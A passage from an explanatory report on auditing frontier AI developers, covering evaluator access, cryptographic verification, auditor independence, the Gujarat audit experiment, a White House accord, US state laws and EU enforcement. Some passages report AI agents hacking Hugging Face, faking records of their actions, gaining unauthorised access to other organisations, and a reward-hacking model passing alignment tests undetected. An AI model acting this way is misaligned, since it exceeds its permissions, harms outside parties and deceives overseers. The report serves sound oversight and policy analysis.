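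Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a gap in the logs. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but when employees' memories are the only evidence, it also lets the company prevent publication by withholding confirmation.

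Assessors can at least tell readers about many of these limits. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm something affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. In its November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

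These disclosures let readers judge how far to rely on the assessor, even though they can't check the hidden evidence themselves. If readers learn, for example, that OpenAI refused access to half of the relevant records, they should have less confidence in a favourable verdict.

### What developers have to lose

Developers worry that assessors who work on site will leave with confidential information. An assessor may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or, without copying any files, learn how engineers solve a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs, separate workrooms and checks on material that leaves the site. They also argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which requires the developer to send login credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be worse than its own.

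These measures protect files better than know-how. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An AI company's own researchers can often move straight to a rival, so an assessor under such a restriction might be a smaller risk than they are. AI changes so quickly that much of what the assessor remembered would be out of date after a year.

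The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report on the breach. An AI developer that invites assessors could likewise end up with reports that its opponents can use in court, while a competitor that refuses assessors avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear it, since an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide little assurance. They suggest letting the developer correct factual errors and publish a reply.

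They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would recreate the problem of the hand-picked records. If companies can withdraw after seeing bad results, the published assessments will look better than the full set. An exit clause would do less harm if the assessor could announce that the company had used it.

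Cost is a bigger obstacle for assessors than for the companies they examine. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could easily afford that much, and it is covering the computing costs of Transluce's pilot. Trained people are scarcer than money, because few organisations can do this work and staff stationed at one developer are unavailable to the others.

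An embedded team can save some time by staying, because it doesn't have to relearn the company's systems or negotiate a new contract after each incident. It may also prevent an incident, which could save the developer far more than the assessment costs. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

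Cryptographers have developed ways to prove certain facts about a file or a computation without revealing it, which resolves some of the conflict between secrecy and proof. These methods could eventually help auditors reach the higher assurance levels, because auditors could rely partly on mathematics or hardware instead of trusting the company.

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string under a modern function such as SHA-256. A company can use this to commit to a log without publishing it:

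1. The company adds some random characters to each record, so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing, and then hashes it.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log.
3. It publishes that final hash.
4. The auditor draws random numbers to choose 149 records.
5. The company shows the auditor those records, along with the few intermediate hashes that connect each one to the published hash.

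The company can't alter a record after learning which ones the auditor chose, because the hashes would no longer match. The public sees only the final hash, and the auditor never sees the other records. The same method can prove that a company released exactly the version of a model that it tested. An ordinary laptop can hash a gigabyte in seconds. But a company could remove the 200 breaches from its log before publishing the hash, and every later check would still succeed.

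A secure enclave lets an auditor run secret test questions on a developer's secret model without either side showing the other what it has. The enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and the enclave releases only the score. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the software it ran. The auditor can verify the signature with the chip maker's public key.

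*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this for safety tests, built with Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model. The protection need not slow a model down much. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that Nvidia H100 chips processed text 4–8% more slowly in their protected mode. The slowdown could be greater for a frontier model that runs across many chips.

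Enclaves are weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, which a developer can do in its own data centre. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that make attestations trustworthy. An auditor who suspects the developer of cheating would therefore want the test to run on machines in a neutral building, or at least in sealed cabinets.

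Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The developer first commits to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The developer then converts the model's calculations into a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them for a particular question and answer. The proof depends on random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. An auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

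Producing these proofs takes much more computation than running the model. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) reports proving a calculation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. An earlier system, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 test answers one after another would take about ten days. Frontier models are probably far larger, and an agent may work on a single task for hours, so for now these proofs are better suited to spot checks on small models than to a full set of frontier tests.

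These methods can prove what a company ran, but not whether the test was a good one. An enclave could certify that a model scored 12% on a biology test, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the questions measured the ability to make a weapon, whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and whether the model had held back. Anthropic has studied a model it calls Hacker-Opus, which learned to pursue rewards at the expense of its instructions. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A zero-knowledge proof would have correctly confirmed that Hacker-Opus passed those tests, without showing that they had missed this inclination.

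## Who chooses, pays and qualifies the auditor

An auditor who can read every log may still write a gentle report if the company can choose a different auditor next year. Auditors therefore need independence as well as access. Independence has five parts:

- **Selection:** who decides which auditor does the work.
- **Payment:** who pays, and whether the amount depends on the result.
- **Termination:** who can end the contract, or withdraw access, before the auditor finishes.
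- **Publication:** who decides what people outside the company learn.
- **Other ties:** shares, consulting work, past or future jobs, family relationships, or beliefs that could sway the auditor.

An auditor can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it chose METR and could presumably end METR's access.

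In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company assesses itself. In a second-party audit, an outside auditor assesses the company under a contract with it. A third-party auditor has no contractual relationship with the company, perhaps because a government appointed it. People often call both second-party and third-party audits "independent". By these definitions, many AI audits described as third-party are second-party, because outsiders usually need an agreement with the developer to see anything confidential.

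An auditor's competence is separate from their independence. A developer's former engineer may understand its models better than any other outsider but still hesitate to criticise old colleagues, while a retired judge with no ties to the industry could easily miss a forged log. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each.

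### An experiment on 473 factories

Economists have tested whether auditors' terms of employment change what they report, though in pollution control rather than AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and filed a report.

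The system had formal safeguards. Each four-person audit team had to hold specified science and engineering degrees and renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

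All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. Roughly half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
3. They sent engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The visits were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
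4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

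The plants also became cleaner. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator, which could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violators.

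The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, repeat checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still wins them business.

### What carries over to AI

The results from firms that worked under both systems are probably the most relevant to AI. They suggest that qualified auditors slant their reports when the client can replace them, and stop when the terms of their work change. Nobody has measured whether AI auditors do this, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But a company that picks and pays its own AI auditor gives that auditor the same incentive.

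Randomly assigning auditors would be harder with frontier AI developers. The Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms, while only a few organisations can audit a frontier developer. If four were qualified and two of those had a conflict of interest, only two would be left to choose between. A newly assigned team would also have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and the developer would want to vet it first.

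Repeat checks would have to be much more frequent as well. With six developers and one audit each per year, a 20% chance of a repeat check would produce about one a year. In roughly a quarter of years there would be none at all:

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

A regulator would need to recheck nearly every audit to learn anything about the auditors.

The engineering colleges could repeat the measurements with the same instruments in the same chimney. A second AI auditor could likewise repeat parts of an audit by drawing a fresh sample of release records or rerunning a test on the same version of a model. But if two teams disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, no measurement can show which is right, so paying auditors for accuracy on that question would mean paying them to agree with each other.

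Central payment doesn't require hundreds of plants, since six developers could pay into a fund that gives auditors a fixed fee whatever they find. But the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would keep paying for auditors who embarrass them.

### The White House accord

Six AI companies have promised to bring in outside auditors, on terms closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

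1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

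The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is verification rather than evaluation, so before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI's monitors worked as intended without asking whether they covered the right activities.

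The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
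| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

Companies must therefore hire an auditor up to a month before they have minimum standards for it to audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a board committee could meet in January to review compliance without any audit findings. Since each company will only "aim to" hold that meeting, missing it would be hard to call a breach.

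In the September accord, companies were asked to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator. In the December White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring safety sounds like a broader job than checking controls, and a company can't literally hire METR if METR won't take its money. But officials may have chosen their words loosely, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that their embedded assessors already meet the commitment.

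Much else is left to the companies:

- **Who qualifies:** the accord calls for an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word. It sets no minimum expertise and no rule about conflicts of interest.
- **What the auditor examines:** the minimum standards are internal, so a company could write modest ones and pass. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may eventually give auditors something common to work from.
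- **What anyone publishes:** the auditor reports to the board committee. The companies have promised to announce a roadmap, but the published commitments include no public audit report.

The accord also has no provision on dismissing auditors, so a company could dismiss one halfway through an unwelcome investigation, hire another, and still have an external auditor.

### Who audits the auditors?

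In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Desai (2026) calls the lack of a definition a "critical gap". Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and customers wouldn't know which to believe. A firm might help design a company's controls and then be hired to assess them, or it might agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

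Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses. This commercial interest does little to weaken the claim that there is a gap, because anyone can confirm it by reading the accord. The interest matters more for the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent review of auditors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Schellman would benefit if companies had to choose an accredited firm.

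In accreditation, an official body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses an audit firm's competence and compliance with standards, and the firm then assesses the company. Certification of people, as Groves and colleagues use the term, recognises an individual professional's competence. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

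This system is useful for the subject it covers, because an accredited firm should know how to review responsibilities, records and procedures, and risks losing its accreditation if its work is poor. But ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages AI, so a firm qualified to audit against it may not know how to test whether a model can break into a power grid. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Homewood and colleagues propose pairing an accounting firm with a firm that tests models, which is one way to get both sets of skills.

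Accreditation does less for independence, because it can require a firm to manage its conflicts of interest but the company still selects and pays the firm. Gujarat's regulator certified its auditors and could decertify them, yet more than a quarter of their reports were false. The interviewees in *Going pro?* supported accreditation or certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some warned that it might not make audits more effective.

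### Nonprofit evaluators and effective altruism

The main designs differ in who controls the auditor's job.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the company | The company | The company | The company, within the contract |
| Nonprofit that refuses payment | The company and the nonprofit, by agreement | Donors | Either of them |
| Accredited firm | The company, from firms with accreditation | The company | The company; the accreditor can also disqualify the firm |
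| Industry body | The body | All its members, through fees | The members together, unless the law requires membership |
| Government assignment | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The agency |

Hiring a firm is the quickest option, and probably the only one that most signatories could arrange by 31 December. The AI company can pick specialists who suit its systems and hold them to a contract. Many businesses already sell this work, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations take a "performance-only view" and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

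A nonprofit that refuses payment has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report. It may still worry about losing access, and it depends on donors with their own views, which critics have focused on. According to Curi, critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes.

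Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left the company to work at METR.

METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers. A spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do.

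These criticisms suggest opposite biases, since someone who took the job fearing an AI catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends or family at the company might play it down. Neither criticism shows that any particular finding was wrong, and Curi reports no such error. The reply about timing is a better defense of the break-in investigation than of future work, because the board seat now exists. Evaluators could handle such cases as judges do, by disclosing the relationship and leaving the case to a colleague. That is harder in a field with few qualified people, but excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company or worries about catastrophe would leave even fewer.

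Auditors' beliefs are harder to regulate than their financial conflicts of interest, since almost anyone who knows enough to audit a frontier developer has views about AI risk. Using auditors with different outlooks and having them publish their reasoning would help. If METR and an accounting firm with no connection to effective altruism read the same logs and reached the same conclusion, critics would have much less reason to complain of bias.

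### An industry body, rival companies or the government

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, sends its own examiners to inspect firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

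A body like this would fix some of what went wrong in Gujarat. A developer couldn't shop around for a lenient examiner, and the examiner's salary wouldn't depend on that developer's goodwill. The body could also keep specialists on permanent staff and apply the same tests to every developer.

But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and the law effectively obliges brokers who deal with the public to join. A similar body for AI might have six members. If they paid equal shares and one left in anger, the body would lose a sixth of its income, so each member would have some of the influence of a paying client. The largest companies might also write standards that suit themselves. Smaller and open-source developers would have reason to worry about this, since they have already been left out of most of the talks on the government's testing framework.

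Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* draws on the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The piece recommends that a company be unable to take back an oversight body's funding or penalise its members for unwelcome decisions, and that the body control its own membership. An AI standards body could adopt similar protections by collecting several years' fees in advance and barring developers' employees from choosing its examiners. It would still need a law, or at least pressure from customers, to stop developers from refusing to join.

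Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and the motivation to find faults. They also have strong reasons to exaggerate those faults, learn trade secrets, or go easy on a competitor that will test their own models. Curi reports that some people doubt such fierce competitors would agree to this.

Government assignment is closest to the Gujarat experiment. An agency could publish a list of qualified auditors, collect a levy from developers, and assign each developer an auditor, choosing at random where several were suitable. The developer would then control neither the appointment nor the fee. This could be a true third-party audit as *Going pro?* defines the term.

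The agency would gain a great deal of power, though. Officials who distrust effective altruists could leave METR off the list, and officials who wanted a model for their own cyber operations could prefer an undemanding auditor. Publishing the criteria and the assignments would make such favouritism easier to spot, but the administration has refused to publish even its testing framework. For now, it wants the industry to organise itself. A White House official told Curi that the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". Congress may disagree, since the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on independent verification.

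All five designs need someone to act on bad findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a co-author of *Going pro?*, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include standards for measurement, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down after a bad report, whereas the accord leaves the response to a committee of the company's board.

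## What regulators can demand and check

The White House accord leaves it to a company's own board to respond when an auditor finds a broken promise. In California, the state attorney general can also respond, because state law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks since 1 January 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and sets a penalty for violating each of these duties, but the company still decides what most of the framework requires. A year before signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).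 SB 53 has none of these requirements.

### What companies must publish in California

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the statute's duties fall on large developers.

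Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is covered, because companies don't always disclose how much computing power they used. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A company that found a more efficient way to train could also build a very capable model below the threshold, and its framework would not legally have to apply to that model.

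SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't set any of the thresholds or require a company to hire an assessor.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Many companies already publish this kind of information in a "system card", which the law accepts in place of a separate report.

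Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, when SB 53 was not yet law. A company that did the same today would have to justify the change publicly if it was material, but it could release the model the day it changed the standard and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

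### Redactions and confidential reports

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These conditions are better than letting companies redact without explanation, but nobody has to approve a redaction, and the company doesn't have to send the state the unredacted version. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the company had hidden something it shouldn't have.

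The public learns even less about models that a company uses only internally, because the company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need them.

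Regulators can also learn from employees. Companies are not allowed to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection is more useful for verification than some of the paperwork, because an employee could reveal a problem that the official summary left out.

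Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. Violations include a company's failure to publish a compliant document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law gives no one the power to delay a release.

### A break-in below the threshold

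California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The state said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

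- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

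A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in that hurts nobody and causes far less damage can therefore qualify only under the last category. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had learned to fake records of their actions. That would fit the category only if someone could show that the agents did it to subvert OpenAI's controls and that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, though another official might have read the clause more broadly.

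Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Even without that bill's other requirements, California could have learned more by setting a lower threshold for incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised, aggregated information about critical incidents each year. These annual reports may contain very little if one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 didn't meet the threshold.

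### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much more like SB 53 through amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits.

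| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
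| Who oversees it | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for later violations |

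The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the state's reporting deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers there will also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Illinois is the first state to require developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The White House accord has no equivalent to the publication rules. However, the Illinois audit is mainly verification, and developers can presumably replace their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat could.

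California has instead worked on the supply of auditors, through two new laws that Moses describes. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-recognised verification organisations, with selection criteria due by 1 May 2027. A company that uses one can cite the audit if someone later sues it over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois requires one, but its first audits will begin before California's register opens.

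### What the EU's AI Office sees

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more information than they get in California, but it may give the public less. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

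A company that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office its complete, unredacted framework within five business days of finalising it. For each model, it also submits a report on the risks it found, the safeguards it adopted and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and send the AI Office the result.

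In the EU, the public gets only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. In California, the company must publish the framework itself, apart from necessary redactions. A company that operates in both places must follow both rules, so Europeans can read the version it publishes in California.

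The code also requires independent external evaluation of each model, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception makes sense because there are so few evaluators, but it could also excuse a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept.

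The code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements, which include evaluating its models, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those requirements. It can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code;
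- require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. For verification, the Commission's power to evaluate models is probably more important than its fines. The Commission can test a developer's claim on the developer's own model, whereas California's disaster agency mostly has to read a summary.

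### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests covered these providers' basic duties, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. The firm had found the office very cooperative before then. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also dealt with cybersecurity and copyright, but the Commission did not name the recipients.

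In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that AI providers should "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

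*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

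The Commission may not have the authority to punish anyone for these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's duties fall on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The Commission could argue that OpenAI already had other models on the market, and that a proper assessment of systemic risk includes controlling a model during development. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and a court may have to decide between them.

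OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post for a company that sells AI compliance training, argues that the Act may not have required this. The code's timetable for incident reports does cover cyberattacks caused by a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, with an initial report due within five days. An EU official therefore received a report about an incident that California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

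So far, outsiders know the subjects of the Commission's questions but not their wording or the answers. They will learn more if the Commission opens a case and publishes a decision.

### Why a binding promise may be a vague one

A law that penalises a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. In the earlier example, a company makes 10,000 release decisions and breaks a precise rule in 200 of them. If a Californian court treated each breach as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $200 million. A company that made the same decisions under a framework promising only "appropriate testing before major releases" might owe nothing.

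The incentive also affects careful companies. In 2024, Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days. If that happened now, and the deadline were in a framework covered by SB 53, disclosing the lapse would mean admitting a violation. A lawyer would probably advise the company to remove the deadline, or at least to make it approximate.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use separate documents to address their legal duties. This could be ordinary administrative practice, but it could also let a company keep its most ambitious commitments in a document that it thinks the law doesn't cover.

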